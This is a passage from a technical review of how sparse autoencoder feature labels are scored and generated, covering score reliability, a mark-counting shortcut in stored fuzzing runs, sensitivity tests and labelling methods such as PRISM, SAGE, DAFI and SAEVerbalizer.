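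The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. Let r be the random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature, both of length 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions they are almost certainly close to right angles. Training can then move the direction to

u = 0.8r + 0.6f

This satisfies the rule, and its cosine similarity to the real feature is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature, but a partial match is still possible. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, the learned part can have a length of at most 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. So a small learned part is enough for fairly good results on these measures.

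The random encoder is the most informative baseline for labels, because a label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and in the other two versions the encoder could learn which texts those should be. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The label score therefore separates learned activation patterns from random ones on average, but a user cannot tell from a single feature's score of 0.75 whether its pattern was learned or random.

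An experiment with artificial data shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence too. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but the top-k type recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. They present all this as criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that tests using a random language model measure something different from tests using a random autoencoder, so a method could pass one and fail the other.

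### How much the pipeline changes a score

A score that responds to the quality of a label is still of little use if it changes every time someone computes it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on four choices unrelated to the autoencoder: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. For comparison, they also varied the autoencoder, using three for each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

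They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. For purity, a language model rates how well each text fits the label, and the score is high if the texts that fit best are also the ones with the highest activations. The shares of variance they highlight are:

| Score | Language model | Largest pipeline factor | Share of variance | Share due to the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
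| Simulation | Pythia | Draw of examples | 59% | Under 7% |
| Detection | Apertus | Collection of texts | 50% | 11% |
| Purity | Pythia | Draw of examples | 67% | Negligible |
| Purity | Apertus | Draw of examples | 62% | Under 11% |

For all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the autoencoder.

They also measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

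reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Suppose the features' long-run average scores have a variance of 0.01, and scoring the same feature repeatedly adds a variance of 0.04. The reliability is then 0.2, and most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia and then for Apertus:

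| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affected simulation and detection scores, which is desirable, but it affected fuzzing scores a great deal. This suggests that fuzzing scores depend partly on phrasing. Drawing new examples made every score unreliable.

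Averaging over several draws would help. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of m draws has reliability

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75. The estimates for simulation and purity are slightly negative, so the formula cannot give a number of draws for them.

Some of this instability may be harmless. Reliability is also low when features are all about equally easy to describe, because there are few real differences to detect. A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specialised. But specialisation is a poor explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict. For every score except fuzzing, the overlap between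 different draws from a single collection was also below or near chance.

Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections, and Paulo and colleagues' medians were similarly steady. This kind of noise is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between averages, such as the one they found between features and neurons in Llama. It could easily produce a gap of two or three points between two autoencoders, or place a single feature near the top of a list.

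### Neuronpedia's stored scores

Each feature on the public website Neuronpedia has a page with its label, the texts that activate it most strongly and, in some cases, stored scores. Visitors can search the labels for a concept.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. A typical run has 20 activating excerpts and five non-activating ones, with some tokens marked in each, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating excerpts the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts it rejects. A scorer that accepts every excerpt gets 0.5, even though it is right on 80% of the excerpts in a typical run.

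The language models used as scorers reached 0.838, while a rule that counts the marks and ignores both the label and the text reached 0.969.

The rule works because the software marks the two kinds of excerpt differently. In an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. In each non-activating excerpt, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up, and this average includes tokens below the 30% threshold. Suppose every activating excerpt has four active tokens with activations of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The software marks two of them, the 4 and the 10, but marks four tokens in each non-activating excerpt. Anyone who knows this can sort the excerpts by counting the marks, without reading the text. In the real runs, activating excerpts averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6.

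The rule requires the number of marks on the non-activating excerpts, which the software calculates from the activations. Chen also tested a second rule that doesn't use this number. It finds the largest number of marks on any excerpt in the run and accepts every excerpt with fewer, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule by looking at the data, so it needed a further test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the result was too uncertain to say which was better.

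Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks using a version of the software that also reproduces the stored order of the excerpts. EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. When Chen rebuilt its sampling procedure, every non-activating excerpt of 32 tokens had a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of activating excerpts had one there. A rule that used only that position scored 0.978.

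### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

Chen tested whether the scorers relied on counting marks by giving non-activating excerpts the same pattern of marks as activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue, whether the middle token was marked. Neuronpedia usually centres an excerpt on its most active token, and Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating excerpt if the middle token had no mark. For Llama the difference was under 4 points.

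The centring matters more for simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token. In 91.3% of activating excerpts, the highest activation fell on the middle token. Predicting an activation only on that token, without using any label, gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

Chen therefore built new excerpts of 64 tokens with the most active token at a random position, and scored 49 features on them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the scorer, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. These differences are the clearest evidence in the study that a score can depend on a label's content. The middle-token rule scored only 0.003 on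 these excerpts.

A correlation over several excerpts mixes two abilities, recognising which excerpts activate the feature and finding the right tokens within them. Chen separates them with the identity

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Of Jev's score of 0.331, 0.285 came from within excerpts. On OpenAI's old GPT-2 XL neurons, by contrast, Jev scored 0.197 to GPT-4's earlier 0.160, but about three quarters of that lead came from telling excerpts apart and little from finding the right tokens within them.

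None of this shows that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new excerpts, but only 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. Chen also rescored one published comparison, between autoencoders with 131,000 and 16,000 features, without the misleading marks. This changed the published gap of 0.03 by only 0.004. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the ranking test was not sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue in half of a set of 43 features, the test did not detect a problem in any of 200 trials.

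### New texts that leave a feature inactive

All of these scores use activating texts that were already collected. They can miss texts that have the same property but don't activate the feature, since randomly chosen non-activating texts seldom include any. To find such texts, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) had GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating excerpts for each feature and write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

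Tian and colleagues left out the label so that a bad label could not make a feature look bad. In early trials, including automatic labels in the prompt had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

One test used an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Chance could explain some of the 82. If the ten texts used for each feature are independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3% chance of being active on five or fewer. Its chance of being active on two or fewer is less than one in 10,000, so the 23 are almost certainly real failures.

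When texts written by GPT-4.1-mini failed to activate a feature, the cause was mostly a gap in the feature rather than an unsuitable text. Human judges compared new texts with the feature's known examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real activating texts.

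Absorption by narrower features is one cause of such gaps. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, where absorption was also worse. The figures probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped being active when they shortened the examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoder and 51% in one with 65,000 features. They note that these exclusions may favour simple features.

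### Finding the source of a failure

A low score does not show whether the label or the feature is at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a visual tool for telling the two apart. Three language models each write a label for every feature, and three kinds of score measure how well the labels predict activations. A researcher then compares the labels, scores and activating texts, and places the feature in one of five categories:

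| Category | What has happened | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the texts | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no common pattern | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |

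The distinction matters because a better prompt may fix a label that overlooks spelling, but relabelling won't help if the feature has no pattern.

Incoherent splitting is hard to detect from scores. If two features were each active on an arbitrary half of all mathematical terms, the label "mathematical terms" would score well for both, because it fits every activating text and almost no random ones. The researcher therefore compares pairs of features with similar directions before judging the labels of single features. A sensitivity test could also reveal the problem, since each feature would stay inactive on about half of the new texts that fit the label.

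Sorting thousands of features by hand is impractical, and Kim and colleagues point out that Neuronpedia gives little guidance on which ones to inspect. Their tool trains a classifier on the researcher's decisions and applies it to the remaining features. It first suggests typical features for the researcher to judge, then borderline ones, and finally those on which several classifiers disagree. Three experts tried it on 16,384 features.

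The weak point is the reliance on agreement. Kim and colleagues have no answer key, so they treat a label as more trustworthy when the three explainers agree on it, though they recognise that language models can share the same biases. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that labels written under different conditions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed substantially, so three similar labels can all be poor predictors of the same feature.

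### What carries over to sentence embeddings

The 2025 and 2026 experiments all used token vectors. Some of the problems they found cannot affect the scores used by Lee and by O'Neill and colleagues, because the scorer receives whole sentences or abstracts, with no marked tokens to count and no excerpt centred on a peak. Chen makes the same point about detection, where the scorer receives unmarked text.

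Other shortcuts are possible, such as length. If a feature depended on a coordinate like the one that tracks query length in SONAR, it could be active mainly on short texts, and length alone would then separate the texts that activate it from those that don't. Shuffling the labels among features would be an easy check. A baking label assigned to a railway feature should fit almost none of the sentences in either of Prism's lists and score close to zero.

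The results on reliability apply more directly. Detection, the closest of the four scores to the one O'Neill and colleagues used, was unreliable for single features when the examples changed. Their score is based on only six abstracts and is likely to have the same problem. Prism's score should be more repeatable, because recomputing it would use the same strongest sentences.

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activations on new texts. Stronger support requires difficult counterexamples and a test against similar features. By this standard, O'Neill and colleagues' labels have moderate support. Prism's labels have less support if GPT-4 wrote and scored them on the same sentences, as Prism's data format suggests.

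Baselines with random components would also be informative. If a random model gives each word a consistent vector, the average of those vectors reflects which words a sentence contains. An autoencoder trained on such averages might well find features for sentences with "not" or "Despite", two of the features Lee reports. It might even find features for some topics, because texts about law share words such as "court". Features for tone would be harder to explain this way. The nearest evidence is Bolukbasi and colleagues' test of random directions in BERT's embedding space, which used human judges and no automatic scores.

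Sensitivity would be easier to measure for sentence embeddings than for tokens. A language model could write ten new sentences like a feature's examples, and researchers could run them through the embedding model and autoencoder to see whether the feature was active. They would not have to shorten excerpts, so they could keep many of the features that Tian and colleagues had to exclude.

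## Labels for several meanings, for effects and from experiments

Most labels come from the texts on which a feature is most active. They can miss the feature's other meanings, the texts that activate it only weakly, and the effect of editing it. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature that is active on sentences about the football club Ajax, a warship called Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War. Shin and Kim recognised all three meanings, but their explainer is given only the ten sentences that activate the feature most strongly. If all ten had come from match reports, the label would probably have been about Dutch football. A user who clamped the feature to keep football out of their search results could then have got worse results for a query about naval history without knowing why.

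Since 2025, researchers have tried four remedies: writing several labels per feature, describing each feature's effect on the output, testing labels by experiment, and training a model to describe each feature's direction itself.

### Several labels for one feature

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write five labels for each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature. Despite the name, their method has no connection with Lee's Prism. It works as follows:

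1. The program runs web text through the language model in excerpts of 512 tokens and records the feature's average activation on each.
2. It picks 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
3. A sentence embedding model turns the excerpts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into five groups.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a label for the group.

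Kopf and colleagues measure how many meanings a feature has by embedding its five labels and averaging the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A low score means the labels differ and the feature is polysemantic. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, and a human annotator who labelled the same groups of excerpts rated it 0.40 on a similar scale. A Gemma feature scored much higher because nearly all its labels were about units of time. Seven people rated eight features in this way, and their ratings mostly followed the score.

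To test a label, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The program then compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small features | Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label from the five strongest texts | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
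| OpenAI's 2023 labels | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Neuronpedia's labels | – | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last row, but it compares the best of five PRISM labels with a single label from each older method. In an earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the researchers shuffled the labels among the GPT-2 XL neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above OpenAI's real labels. The unshuffled labels scored 0.85, so they do contain information about the neurons. But a typical PRISM label was no better than OpenAI's, and a user reading all five would not know which one to trust. A fairer test would count a text as predicted if it fits *any* of the five labels, then measure how many activating texts the labels cover and how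 many other texts they wrongly include.

For the Gemma features, the average is below 0.5, so texts written to fit the labels activated the features less than random texts did. The sampling may partly explain this. If a feature is active in only 0.2% of excerpts, about 800 of the 1,000 chosen excerpts do not activate it, and some of the five labels will describe unrelated text. This affects neurons less because they are active much more often.

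The method also does little to address weak activations, since it takes all its excerpts from the top 1%. In a separate check, Kopf and colleagues found that scores for the top quarter of activations were close to the standard result, while scores for the lower quarters were worse.

They used an embedding model only to sort excerpts and compare labels, and did not label the features of sentence embeddings. The method should be easy to adapt to them, because it needs only a set of texts that activate the feature. The Ajax sentences would probably separate well, since ordinary embeddings group texts by topic. For a feature that responds to wording, such as "there is", grouping by topic could produce five misleading labels about five unrelated subjects.

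### Labels based on a feature's effect

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also label features by what they make a model more likely to write. One example is a feature that is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Either description alone would be a poor label, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

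They used two ways to find a feature's effect. Vocabulary projection, which is also the first step of Arad and colleagues' output score, multiplies the feature direction v by the model's output table W to get a score for every token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

One method scores tokens for a feature with a single matrix multiplication and no input text, after applying LayerNorm, the rescaling that the model normally applies just before this multiplication. GPT-4o mini then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. Another method, token change, clamps the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, then shows the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. It resembles EleutherAI's labels for intervention scoring.

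Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge reads three sets of texts that the model wrote while the program raised the labelled feature or one of two random features. The label passes if the judge matches it to the right set, which guessing would achieve a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed, for features of the models' main token vectors:

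| Basis of the label | Gemma 2 2B, input | Gemma 2 2B, output | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| All three labels joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

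On Gemma, the combined evidence clearly beat the strongest examples on both tests. On the output test for the Llama features, vocabulary projection did worse than the strongest examples, and token change did about equally well. These results do not support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that labels based on effects do better on this test for every model.

A label can pass the input test even if only one of its five sentences activates the feature, and only weakly. But if none of the ten sentences activates it, both averages are zero and the label fails. This probably explains how labels for sparse features can score well below 50%.

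The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% the effect was a more general version of the input, and in another 23% the two labels described different parts of a larger whole. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. A label that correctly describes a feature's inputs can therefore mislead someone who wants to edit the feature.

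Labels based on effects can also help activate features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 features that were inactive on all of Neuronpedia's text and built up to 1,600 prompts for each from its output tokens and labels. Among features of the main token vectors, 62% were activated by at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% of features from another part of the model. Some of these successes could be luck, because each feature had so many attempts. Testing the features on prompts made from random tokens would show how many.

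Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only text-generating models. Neither of their methods works directly on a sentence embedding model, because it does not predict tokens. With a decoder such as Contra's or SONAR's, an explainer could compare the sentences decoded before and after an edit. For search, it could read the documents whose embeddings have the highest dot product with the feature direction, because raising the feature in a query increases their scores most.

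### Agents that test their own labels

An explainer that reads a fixed set of examples cannot check its guesses. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 can run experiments. It reads a feature's ten strongest excerpts and proposes four labels, including at least one about what should *not* activate the feature. For each label it writes a test text, and the program runs the text through the language model and reports the feature's activation. GPT-5 then does one of four things:

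- It accepts the label if the activation matches the prediction.
- It rejects the label after repeated failures.
- It refines the label after a partial match.
- If the result contradicts the prediction, it keeps the label for now and writes a different text to find out why.

At the end, GPT-5 combines the accepted labels into one description, which can list several meanings.

One feature of Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia label about English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For a Gemma feature labelled as locks in multithreaded code, SAGE confirmed that Python, C++ and Java code activated the feature and that "He turned the lock on the door" did not.

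Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out excerpts with strong, medium and weak activations. Averaged over four layers, the results were:

| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
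|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The larger gains are in generative accuracy, which is similar to the test SAGE uses to revise its labels. This measure also has the opposite bias to detection with random excerpts. It penalises labels that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow, because every sentence written from a narrow label may activate the feature. The gains in predictive accuracy are more convincing but much smaller, and the study covers only ten features per layer.

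SAGE's labels can also be hard to use. One describes an "m-final subword detector" and ranks the vowels that can come before the "m". The label may be accurate, but someone browsing thousands of features would need a shorter one.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for evidence against a label in existing text. They select sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These sentences are much better than random ones at revealing that a label is too broad. Their labels consist of separate components, so a label can describe a feature with several meanings. The explainer explores a tree of possible revisions to the label. They report better labels than existing methods produce.

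A feature that seems to represent reasoning may respond only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" in the case of backtracking. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that sparse autoencoders may favour such stable cues over the more varied patterns of reasoning itself. They test whether a feature is responding to these cues by inserting the suspected tokens into other text and by having a language model write counterexamples.

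Neither SAGE nor the two studies led by Ma used sentence embeddings. SAGE's loop would work on them with little change, because it requires only a way to measure a feature's activation on a new text.

### An agent for both inputs and outputs

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presented DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. It scores each description and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

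The input score addresses SAGE's bias towards narrow labels. A language model writes texts that fit the label and near misses that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature above a threshold, and rejection is the share of near misses that do not. The score is their harmonic mean:

input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

Suppose a feature responds to "can't", and the model writes ten texts of each kind for three possible labels:

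| Label | Fitting texts | Near misses | Coverage | Rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative contractions | 3 with "can't", 7 with "won't" or "don't" | 10 with "cannot" or "do not" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| "Can't" in questions | 10 questions with "can't" | 6 statements with "can't", 4 questions with "won't" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| "Can't" | 10 with "can't" | 10 with other contractions, 1 of which activates the feature | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

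The second label would get a perfect score for generative accuracy, but the six statements show that it is too narrow. DAFI accepts an input label only if coverage and rejection are both at least 0.8, so only the third label passes.

The score can still miss a separate meaning. Near misses for the label "the football club Ajax" would probably be about other football clubs. None would mention a ship, so the label could get a perfect score. Finding the ship requires a wider search. DAFI's tool for this puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. In a test on 100 features, labels that started from this search scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples.

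For the output score, DAFI raises the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. A judge marks the tokens that fit the output label. The score is the marked tokens' share of the total increase, minus a penalty for marked tokens that became less likely.

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE, and its output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for token change. These comparisons favour DAFI because it revises its labels using the same scores, while token change gets a single attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the labels and served as the main judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the judging, its verdicts on whether the output label passed matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in 87% of cases.

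Liu and colleagues then examined 215 features whose input and output labels had both passed. In 29.3% of them, the two meanings were the same, as with a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, they were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no established connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

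The 70.7% of features with different input and output meanings therefore include many mild cases. Someone who raised the tourism feature would probably be satisfied with text about Malibu, but raising the progress feature would not produce what its label suggested.

DAFI's descriptions also helped to choose features for editing. On AxBench concepts in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues ranked features by how suitable they seemed, then measured the steering score as they kept more or fewer of them. Overall, DAFI's ranking did 23.2% better than using every feature and 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' output score. By these figures, the output score did slightly worse than using every feature, so its success on the larger Gemma model may not carry over to the smaller one.

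DAFI's main drawback is that it uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, roughly 157 times as many as token change. Labelling all 12,288 features in Shin and Kim's autoencoder would take about 9.3 billion tokens, so an agent like this is more practical for checking the few features that someone plans to edit.

Liu and colleagues tested features from Gemma and Qwen language models, not sentence embeddings. The input score would work unchanged on embeddings, but the output score would need a decoder or a set of search results in place of next-token probabilities.

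### Putting a feature's direction into words

The other methods all infer a label from a feature's behaviour. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead train a language model to describe the feature direction itself. The model receives the same short prompt every time, asking for an explanation. At one layer, the program adds the feature direction v to the vectors of some of the prompt's tokens:

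h′ = h + α · n · v / ‖v‖

Here h is a token's vector, n is the average length of the vectors being changed, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The later layers process the changed vectors, and the model generates a label without being given any texts that activate the feature.

The training data are features paired with their Neuronpedia labels. A language model first removes pairs in which the examples have no clear pattern, the label is vague, or the examples do not support the label. Training then adjusts only the layers after the one where the program adds the direction, which leaves the earlier layers, and therefore the meaning of the directions, unchanged.

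To check the results, a judge decides whether each new label agrees with Neuronpedia's label for a feature that was not in the training data. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 pairs, gave these results:

| Test features | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that passed the training filter | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that passed a stricter filter | 1.2% | 56.1% |
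| 200 from the start of the dictionary, stricter filter | 2.5% | 80.5% |

The autoencoder's training prioritises features at the start of the dictionary, which may make them easier to describe. Agreement was much lower for later layers and smaller models. After training on 12,000 pairs, agreement for the last layer tested in the 1B model was between 4% and 7% on the three test sets.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia does not establish that a label is correct. The training and test labels both come from texts that strongly activate the features, so the model could learn to repeat the mistakes of the method it is meant to replace. In other cases, the trained model scores lower because its label is more precise than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model writes "forever", the word that activates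 the feature most strongly in every example.

A model could produce plausible labels from its general knowledge of what labels look like, but a faithful label has to depend on the feature direction. Some evidence suggests that the model's labels do depend on it. The direction is the only input that differs between features, so the model could not match half of the labels without using it. When Meng and colleagues trained and tested the model with α reduced to 0.01, agreement on the first test set fell from 52.3% to 18.9%. Adding two directions also gave sensible combined labels, such as "love of coffee" from a direction for coffee and one for love and enthusiasm.

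Reversing a direction gave less clear results. The label "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the direction's sign. But the topic hardly changed, so the model may partly recognise a topic whichever way the direction points. These are also selected examples.

Stronger tests would check the labels against the feature's behaviour. One could use each label to write texts that fit it and texts that narrowly miss, as DAFI does, and compare the scores with those of labels shuffled among the features. Features with wrong Neuronpedia labels would be especially informative. If the trained model repeated the mistakes, it would have learned to imitate the old explainer, but if its labels matched the real activations, it would have used information from the direction. Testing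 random directions would show whether the model also writes confident labels where there may be nothing to describe. This is likely, because it was trained only on features with clear labels.

After training, the model can label a feature without searching a large collection of text. It also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer, with 64.4% agreement on features that passed the training filter. To label features from other Gemma models, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map between the two models' token vectors and applied it to the feature directions. Agreement was 18.2% for the 1B model, compared with 17.6% for a version trained directly on that model, and 32.8% for the 4B model, compared with 37.6% for a version trained directly on it.

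They did not try sentence embeddings. Their map relies on matching vectors for the same token in two models, and a sentence embedding has no separate token vectors. One could instead learn a map from sentence embeddings to the average token vectors of the same sentences, but those averages may differ too much from the single directions the labelling model was trained on.
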